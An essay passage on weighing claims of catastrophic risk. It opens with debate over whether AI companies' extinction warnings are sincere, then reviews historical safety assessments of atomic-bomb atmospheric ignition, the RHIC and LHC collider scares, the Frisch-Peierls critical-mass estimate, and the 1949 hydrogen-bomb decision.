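Many critics of the AI industry say that stories about existential risk serve technology companies by drawing attention away from the harms of existing products, as Hoes and Gilardi describe. The stories might also attract investors, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Strict safety rules could help rich companies too, since they may find the rules easier to follow than their smaller competitors do. Critics can point out that heads of AI companies, as well as scientists, signed the May 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

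The accusation that these warnings are a sales technique is plausible for some speakers, but it is a weak explanation of where the worry came from. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines might design better machines until they far surpassed people, and he added a condition about keeping them under control. No industry then could have profited from the idea. Alarm is also a risky sales technique, and tobacco companies never used it. A company that tells legislators its product might kill everyone invites them to ban it.

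The two accusations are compatible, because a company could tell investors that its technology will transform the world while telling regulators that everything is under control. Sparrow gives examples of nanotechnology enthusiasts doing much the same.

### Sincere and strategic claims

The strongest evidence that people have chosen a public position strategically is that they say something different in private. Internal documents showed this for tobacco and oil companies, but only after lawsuits or leaks, and often decades too late to help the officials who needed the evidence. Until such documents come out, outsiders can compare what a company tells regulators with what it tells investors, who can sue if it misleads them about important risks.

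It is easier to check when someone adopted a view. If they held it before they had any stake in it, the stake cannot explain why they adopted it, although it may explain why they have kept it. Someone who suddenly changes their view just before a vote on regulation deserves more suspicion.

What people give up by making a claim can also help show whether they believe it. The scientists who warned against mirror life were giving up research they had hoped to do. An AI company that says it fears catastrophe could show its sincerity by delaying a profitable product, or by supporting binding rules that would hurt it at least as much as its rivals. A sceptical company could accept legal liability for the disaster it calls impossible. This test can mislead too, because a company may accept a small loss to gain a good reputation, and an honest company may oppose a rule because it is badly written.

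A sincere expert should be able to name a result that would change their mind, and should respond if that result appears. People who keep changing the standard of proof may be protecting an interest, or they may just be stubborn, which is common among sincere experts.

An advocate who persuades the public that every expert on the other side can be bought may lead people to stop listening to experts on either side. In a 2014 experiment with 1,329 Americans, suggesting that politics had influenced the science undermined a message about the scientific consensus on climate change for almost all partisans.

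A person's motives affect how strong their claim is as evidence, but not whether it is true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new technology is dangerous. An independent expert would warn about it 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it were not, so a warning from that expert should raise the listener's estimate to about 31 per cent. An expert who sells a defence against the technology would warn about it 90 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 80 per cent of the time if it were not, so the same warning should raise the estimate only to about 11 per cent.

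A listener who learns of the expert's financial interest should therefore move most of the way back to 10 per cent, but not below it. Many people instead treat a self-interested warning as a sign that the technology is safe, or a self-interested denial as a sign that it is dangerous. That would make sense only if the speaker were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. If a company's own scientists have privately tested its product and found a danger, however, their results are evidence about the danger as well as about the company's honesty.

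## When physicists judge whether their own experiments could be catastrophic

Physicists have had to decide several times whether one of their own experiments might destroy the world. Everyone in these disputes accepted that engineers could build the machine, so they argued only about the last factor in the three-factor formula, the chance of catastrophe once the machine exists. The people best qualified to estimate that chance were usually the ones who wanted to run the experiment.

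### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic bomb would make the surrounding air extremely hot. Nitrogen nuclei might then fuse and release enough energy to make their neighbours fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked through the problem and, as he later told Horgan, found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

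Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against atmospheric ignition in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains their reasoning. A burning region can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the region loses it. The energy goes first to the nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons. The electrons radiate X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The report called the ratio of energy loss to energy production the safety factor, and a value above 1 means the reaction dies out.

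Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report deliberately overestimated the danger. It assumed, for example, that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that two nitrogen nuclei could give. Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded energy production at every temperature. The ratio of losses to production, called the safety factor, was lowest, at about 1.6, when the air was hotter than 100 billion degrees. A real bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, at which nitrogen hardly fuses.

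The report still allowed a distant chance that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because there was so little experimental data. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to supply the data. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the report had assumed. (For security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the measurements mattered.)

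The physicists were right about the hazard, but they checked it under poor conditions. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists had a strong motive to find the bomb safe to test. He compares their calculation with one for Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. Its designers predicted a yield of 5 megatons but got three times that, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not add to the yield.

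An error of that size would exceed a safety factor of 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair, because the factor fell that low only at temperatures far above those any bomb reaches, and only under a series of pessimistic assumptions. Ord's remedy is still sensible. One team could have argued as strongly as possible against testing the bomb, while another repeated the analysis without seeing the original. Both could have worked in secret.

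Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, raised a similar worry in 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test. He feared more for the reputation of science than for the planet. He thought people might turn against science in general if they later learned that physicists had relied on a flimsy safety argument.

### Compton's three in a million

Most people first heard of the ignition question in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, a ninth as large.

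It is hard to see how any calculation could have produced either figure. The 1946 report gives no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the number, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had long maintained that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable.

Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never seems to have corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Nobody can now be sure that Compton set such a limit. If he did, it was permissive, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945 and a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to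 nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

### How a collider might destroy the Earth

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, describes a scare over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was preparing to start the collider, a letter writer asked in Scientific American whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not a credible risk but added, apparently as an afterthought, that the collisions might produce something called strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the Sunday Times still ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

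Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks. Some theorists have suggested that large amounts of such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

The danger depends on the strangelet's electric charge. A positive strangelet would surround itself with electrons, as a nucleus does, and do no harm. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, which would make the strangelet positive. It might then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how this could continue until the Earth became a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius.

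Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to assess the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found each condition for a strangelet disaster unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last and be negatively charged, and the collider would have to make them. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. Even a generous model gave one strangelet of a typical dangerous kind in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

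### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

That estimate could be wrong if the theory behind it is wrong, so both groups of physicists also looked for similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they hit the Moon's surface directly because it has no atmosphere to shield it. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that high-energy iron nuclei strike other iron nuclei there about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second. That makes about 10²⁸ collisions in five billion years, and none has turned the Moon into strange matter.

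The same reasoning also addresses the fear that a violent collision could tip empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Cosmic rays have already caused about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions near enough and early enough for any such destruction to have reached us by now. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number puts the risk below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

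For strangelets, however, Dar and colleagues found a gap in the Moon argument. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris moves at almost the speed of light, and a strangelet would probably break apart before it could stop. At RHIC two nuclei collide head-on, so a strangelet could end up almost at rest.

They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in the gas that forms new stars, and would eventually destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this rate, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet is less than 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten years.

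This argument has a gap too. Strangelets that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second would decay in space long before they reached a star, but at RHIC they could live long enough to hit something. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that the bound fails in this case, and relied mainly on the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets would never form.

### A "comfortable margin of error"

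Jaffe and colleagues issued their review in October 1999 and revised it in 2000. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, worked out what each version's Moon argument implied for a ten-year run.

| Assumptions about strangelets | Bound in first version | Bound in revised version | Expected deaths at revised bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Intermediate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
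| Least favourable | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The last column multiplies the bound by the six billion people then alive. The first version said that even the two weaker bounds, one of which allowed a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, left "a comfortable margin of error".

Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake. Their upper bound on the risk of catastrophe was two in a billion per year, and they concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at that rate, the expected number of catastrophes in 500 million years is one, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Multiplied by the world's population, their bound allowed 120 expected deaths over the planned ten years. Kent argued that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula replied in New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the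 world's population.

The multiplication is standard in risk analysis, and Kent was right to insist on it. Because the bounds give only the maximum risk, the figures of 120 and 60,000 are upper limits on expected deaths, not predictions. Kent agreed that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. He objected to the physicists' presenting the bounds as sufficient reassurance on their own.

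In 2015 he suggested how the Brookhaven panel might have gone wrong. If N is the number of dangerous strangelets that cosmic rays should have made on the Moon, the chance that the Moon is still there is

P(Moon survives) = e⁻ᴺ

On the least favourable assumptions in the first version, if a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, N would be about 10,000 and the Moon would have had virtually no chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe. But if the chance of catastrophe at RHIC is one in 10,000, N is about 1 and the Moon had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so its survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

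After Kent criticised the first version, the panel removed the reassuring phrases and said that it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. That was a proper scientific correction, but it may have had no effect on the decision to authorise RHIC. Kent understood that the US government had made that decision partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to obtain approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

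### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Jaffe and colleagues easily dismissed the risk of black holes, because gravity between particles at RHIC is extremely weak compared with the nuclear force. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva, would reach higher energies. In 2001 two physicists suggested that if the LHC made tiny black holes, researchers could use them to test Stephen Hawking's theory that black holes evaporate. Most theorists expected any such holes to evaporate immediately, but critics asked why safety should depend on a theory that the machine might be used to test.

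In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with a layered argument, which Ord and colleagues summarise. Giddings and Mangano first showed that several physical theories all predict rapid evaporation.

Even if those theories are wrong and the holes are stable, cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years. Holes that kept an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless. Only neutral ones could have passed straight through. The LHC would therefore be dangerous only if black holes shed their charge quickly but did not evaporate, and current physics suggests that these two properties are probably incompatible.

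Giddings and Mangano then supposed that stable, neutral black holes do exist. In some versions of the theory, such a black hole would not consume the Earth within the planet's remaining lifetime. In versions where it would consume the Earth sooner, it would also quickly consume white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes that cosmic rays would make. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are much too old for this to be happening. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group, to which Mangano belonged, reached the same conclusion that year.

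### If the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues admired this layered approach but thought it left out the possibility of error. In their formula, described in the first section, the total risk is the risk if the safety argument is sound plus the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in ten thousand. Then

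Total risk = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The total risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the physicists' calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total. Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small can describe the risk if the physics is right, but nobody can be that sure it is.

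An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, at between 20 and 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within. The Castle Bravo designers understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model. Ord and colleagues considered arithmetic errors in the argument of Dar and colleagues, which they counted as having about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. Kent's own paper misstated one of Brookhaven's bounds by a factor of two, and he corrected it only in 2015, after Johnson queried the figures.

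The safety case for RHIC had a more serious flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. We would therefore observe that the Earth had survived whether such disasters were common or rare. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with a model of when planets form, and put the risk at less than 10⁻¹² a year.

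The best reply to Ord and colleagues, which they make themselves, is that independent arguments reduce the part of the risk that comes from possible flaws. If a second argument also gives a risk of one in a billion and has its own one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only one time in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1.1 in a billion. But real arguments are seldom fully independent. If a shared assumption means that the second argument fails in one of every ten cases in which the first does, the total is about 11 in a billion. Kent noted that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments about strangelets overlap in this way, because the cosmic-ray bounds also rely on theory.

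Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to the LHC. They supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of catastrophe if the safety case was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

But a mistake in a safety argument does not make the experiment dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues observed that the odd assumptions needed to invalidate the cosmic-ray bounds would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. Even if the white dwarf argument failed, the LHC would still have to make black holes that were stable, neutral and fast-growing to cause a catastrophe. This is a good reason to put the risk of catastrophe, if the argument is flawed, far below 0.15 per cent, although physicists could be wrong about that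 too.

### Physicists on both sides of the table

Brookhaven's director chose all four members of the laboratory's panel. They knew the subject. Robert Jaffe had helped to develop the theory of strange matter in 1984, and Jack Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at Brookhaven that found none, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). Dar, De Rújula and Heinz worked in CERN's theory division while CERN was planning similar collisions. Four of the five members of the LHC safety group were CERN physicists.

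These physicists would have died in any catastrophe that destroyed the planet, so they had a strong reason to avoid one. But reviewers who sincerely want to be safe may also hope the experiment will go ahead, and so check a reassuring result less carefully than an alarming one. The Brookhaven panel's mistake was in judging what a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the world would mean to the public, not in its physics. A risk analyst would probably have caught it at once.

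Excluding everyone with an interest in colliders would leave very few people who understand strangelets. Kent proposed that experts with no stake take part in the debate, and that everyone agree on an acceptable level of risk before an experiment is ready to run. Ord and colleagues suggested that a "red team" of devil's advocates exchange criticisms with the main assessors. Publication also helps a great deal. The collider reviews, unlike the wartime calculations, were public, so an outsider could find their mistakes within months. CERN gave Kent financial support while he wrote his critique.

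Both colliders have since run for years without harming anyone, as the reviewers predicted. This is weak evidence that the reviewers assessed small risks well, since the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been one in 100,000.

### The lawsuits

Walter Wagner, who had written the letter about black holes to Scientific American, went to court to stop RHIC and failed. In March 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others in a federal court in Hawaii. They wanted the LHC stopped until the American government had reviewed its dangers under environmental law.

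In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, the judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the LHC's cost and did not control it, so the environmental law did not apply. The judge acknowledged that the debate mattered to people other than physicists, but did not have to decide who was right about black holes. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It ruled that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue, and that any destruction of the Earth would not result from the government's failure to write an environmental report.

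Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about the LHC in the same year and came a little closer to addressing the substance of the claim. It said the complainant had to give a coherent account of how the experiment might cause the alleged damage, however large that damage would be.

Judges have good reason to be wary of such cases. When they decide whether to grant an injunction, they commonly consider both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. If the harm is the end of the world, almost any probability above zero seems to justify stopping the experiment, and a plaintiff could close any laboratory by thinking of a way its work might cause a catastrophe. But if judges simply defer to the experts, they may be relying on people whose careers depend on the experiment.

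To help courts avoid both of these outcomes, Johnson proposed that judges examine how the safety assessment was produced instead of evaluating the physics. They could ask how settled the underlying theory is, whether the analysis shows signs of careless work, whether the organisation tends to overlook bad news, and what the assessors stand to gain. Courts already ask such questions about witnesses and companies.

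With RHIC, a judge who knew no particle physics could have noticed that the laboratory's director had chosen the panel, that the panel had called a one in 10,000 bound comfortable, and that it had then withdrawn the remark without the laboratory seeking new approval. The weakness of Johnson's method is that a badly reviewed experiment may still be safe, as RHIC almost certainly was. A judge who finds such faults would therefore do better to order a new, independent review than to ban the experiment. This might have delayed RHIC by a few months.

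## How new calculations changed nuclear weapons policy

The argument over nuclear weapons was mostly about whether anyone could make one, while the collider disputes were about whether colliders were dangerous. Nobody doubted that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than an ordinary one would kill a great many people.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told an audience in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", according to a Times report quoted by Today in Science History. In other reports, he limited the remark to present means and knowledge, which makes it a claim about what engineers could achieve at the time, not about what was physically possible. He knew how much energy the nucleus held and, according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, feared that someone might release it before people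 had learned to live in peace.

The evidence available in 1933 supported Rutherford. Experimenters were firing charged particles at nuclei, but nearly all the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech and soon thought of another method. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of reactions could double repeatedly, and after 80 doublings it would roughly equal the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know which element would do this, but he patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Rutherford's dismissal applied only to the method he had in mind, as did Smalley's argument about fingers.

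### From tonnes to a kilogram

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. Within months several laboratories had found that this splitting, called fission, releases more neutrons. This made Szilard's chain reaction plausible, but a bomb still seemed to need an impractical amount of uranium.

The amount of uranium needed to sustain a chain reaction depends on how many neutrons escape. Fission produces neutrons throughout a lump of uranium, and they escape through its surface. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. At the critical mass, neutron production balances the losses, and above it the reaction grows.

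According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass in the autumn of 1939 but put no numbers into it because nobody knew them well. The critical mass of natural uranium appeared to be measured in tonnes. A later American calculation gave 27 tonnes for uranium-238, which makes up 99.3 per cent of natural uranium, and even that much might not have exploded.

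Around February 1940 Otto Frisch, another refugee in Birmingham, asked Peierls what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235, the rare lighter form. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, worked out the answer for the British government in a few steps:

1. They assumed that almost every neutron that struck a uranium-235 nucleus would split it, and that each nucleus presented a target of 10⁻²³ square centimetres.
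2. With a target of that size, a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus.
3. With 2.3 new neutrons per fission, the critical radius would be 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
4. A sphere of that radius would weigh about 600 grams, so a kilogram would be enough for a bomb.

They also explained why earlier schemes that used water to slow the neutrons would not make a useful bomb. The number of neutrons would take at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) in those schemes, compared with about 4 × 10⁻⁹ seconds with fast neutrons in uranium-235. Going from one neutron to as many as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium takes about 56 such steps, which is roughly 6 milliseconds for the slow reaction and less than a quarter of a microsecond for the fast one. The slow bomb would burst its container and stop reacting after releasing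 little more energy than ordinary explosives.

The figure of 600 grams was badly wrong. Nobody had measured the target area of uranium-235 for fast neutrons, and the critical mass is very sensitive to it. In this simple model the critical radius is proportional to 1/(ρσ), where ρ is the density of the metal and σ is the target area. The mass is proportional to the density times the cube of the radius, so

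M ∝ 1 / (ρ²σ³)

Halving the target area multiplies the critical mass by eight. The true area is roughly an eighth of what Frisch and Peierls assumed, and the critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. It would be even higher, but the metal is denser than they assumed and nuclei scatter some escaping neutrons back. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless calls their analysis fundamentally sound.

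The mistake made the bomb look much easier to produce. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb in ten days. At that rate, 50 kilograms would have taken 500 days. But they identified the critical size as the main uncertainty and proposed separating a small amount of uranium-235 to resolve it. The correction from 600 grams to 50 kilograms mattered less to governments than the earlier reduction from tonnes, because an aeroplane can carry 50 kilograms of uranium.

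### From the memorandum to the Manhattan Project

The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea of a uranium bomb. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb feasible. It would contain about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. A separation plant would cost about £5 million, and the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, since a lump of uranium-235 below the critical mass does not explode.

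The United States had been considering uranium since October 1939, when President Roosevelt replied to a warning from Albert Einstein that Szilard had arranged. But most of the American work was on nuclear power, and a review by the National Academy of Sciences in July 1941 disappointed Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research. Days later he received a draft of Britain's MAUD report. *The MAUD Report*, from the Department of Energy, credits the British report with turning the American effort around, partly because Bush, his colleague James Conant and Roosevelt respected its authors. The same calculation from unknown physicists might have had much less influence.

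Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 without waiting for a new American review. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without further permission (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

The National Academy of Sciences (1941) delivered its new review on 6 November. It put the mass of uranium-235 needed at between 2 and 100 kilograms, but said that the exact size was not of major importance because a bigger bomb would also do more damage. The reviewers expected each kilogram to be as destructive as 30 tons of TNT, much less than the roughly 160 tons implied by the British figures. They still recommended urgent development. They thought that bombs might be available in three or four years, and estimated $50 million to $100 million for a separation plant and about $30 million for other costs. The first test came in July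 1945, within their timetable, but the whole project, which also made plutonium, cost about $2 billion.

Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor had brought the United States into the war, and approved the full industrial effort that December. Besides the calculations, the war and fear of a German bomb were reasons to go ahead. Frisch and Peierls had argued that the best answer to a German bomb would be a counter-threat.

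The physicists around Szilard had been warning Washington about Germany since 1939, with modest results. The American effort sped up in the autumn of 1941, after the British report and before Pearl Harbor. This timing suggests that the new estimate made a difference, by turning a general fear of Germany into a project with a size, a cost and a completion date.

### What the advisers wrote in 1949

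An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing light ones. Physicists had seriously discussed the hydrogen bomb, which they called the super, since 1942. They planned to use an atomic bomb to ignite a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Because deuterium is cheap and a designer could keep adding more, the explosion seemed to have no upper limit.

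The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Some American scientists and members of Congress wanted to respond with an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, asked its committee of scientific advisers whether to start one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee.

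All eight members present at the General Advisory Committee's meeting opposed the programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, or "super". Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) still gave an imaginative and concerted effort a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. It also said that theory could not settle whether a design would work, so researchers would have to build and test it, perhaps several times.

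The committee wrote that its reasons came "in large part from the technical nature of the super", which included the bomb's unlimited power as well as doubts about whether it would work and the resources it would take. The committee objected to the unlimited power because it expected the weapon to slaughter civilians. The programme also needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs. One neutron can make an atom of either, and a plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much, so making a kilogram of tritium meant giving up about 80 kilograms of plutonium.

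Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex recommending that the United States never produce the hydrogen bomb, then called the "super." They said that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that its danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They also argued that if the Soviet Union used a super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

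Their figures for damage help explain this last argument. The radius of blast damage grows roughly as the cube root of the energy E, so the damaged area A follows

A ∝ E^(2/3)

A bomb with 100 times the energy devastates about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy devastates about 100 times the area. The annex gave a range of 20 to 100 times the area. A country with hundreds of atomic bombs could already destroy as much as several supers could.

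The six did write that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the super, and that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that it was feasible until world opinion changed. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex that called the super "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge. Their moral objection and their proposal would have made sense even if the super had been easy to build.

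The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, repeated the better-than-even odds and estimated that the bomb would take at least three years to build. It added that the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time. Three of the five commissioners opposed development for the time being. One of them, Henry Smyth, argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Gordon Dean, one of the two, warned that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

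### Truman's order and the new design

On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead, although nobody had a working design. Calculations that year made the existing design, known as the "super", look less feasible. Early in the year, the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated by hand that igniting its deuterium would take much more tritium than Edward Teller, its leading advocate, had expected. Later that year, Ulam and Enrico Fermi found that even if the deuterium ignited, the reaction would probably die out because the fuel would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. Calculations on early electronic computers supported these findings.

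The programme continued anyway. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. This was a new invention rather than an improved estimate for the old design, and it quickly persuaded many of the doubters. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a device based on the new design in the Pacific. The explosion was equivalent to about 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times the Hiroshima bomb, but the device was the size of a small building and no aircraft could have dropped it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953 and its first full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

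### "Technically sweet"

In 1954 the government held hearings on whether to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reproduces much of the testimony. Oppenheimer called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so people could also argue against wanting the bomb even if they could have it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He doubted that the 1949 report would have had the same tone if he and his colleagues had known what they learned by early 1951.

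Oppenheimer also testified that the committee had not based its recommendation on lack of feasibility. It had objected, he said, because it "did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". The report supports him on this point, since it gave the bomb better than even odds. This is evidence against the apparent explanation that moral restraint depended on a technical obstacle and collapsed when the obstacle disappeared.

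At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer had a reason to tie his opposition to the hydrogen bomb to an obsolete design, since this made him look less like someone who had obstructed national defence. His statement that he simply disliked the weapon is more credible because it helped his accusers.

The two statements are easier to reconcile if feasibility mattered mainly because of what it implied about the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer testified that, with the later technical knowledge, the committee would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands and would have recommended going ahead at full speed. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* likewise attributes his change of position largely to a belief that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was inevitable.

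Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that in 1949 an adviser sees a 60 per cent chance that the super is feasible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that the Soviet Union will build it while the United States holds back. Restraint then carries a 30 per cent risk of a Soviet monopoly. A simple working design raises the chance of feasibility to 100 per cent. It should also raise the chance that the Soviet Union builds the weapon, perhaps to 90 per cent, because Soviet physicists can discover the same design. The risk of a Soviet monopoly is now 90 per cent, although the adviser's view of whether the weapon is evil has not changed.

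Oppenheimer's best-known remark suggests a less calculating motive. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, adding that people argue about what to do with it only afterwards. Both motives probably influenced him, and his testimony does not show how much each mattered. Whichever mattered more, an adviser who objects to a weapon on moral grounds takes a risk by adding that it may not work, because officials may treat a working design as an answer to the moral objection too.

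### The Soviet test and the Korean War

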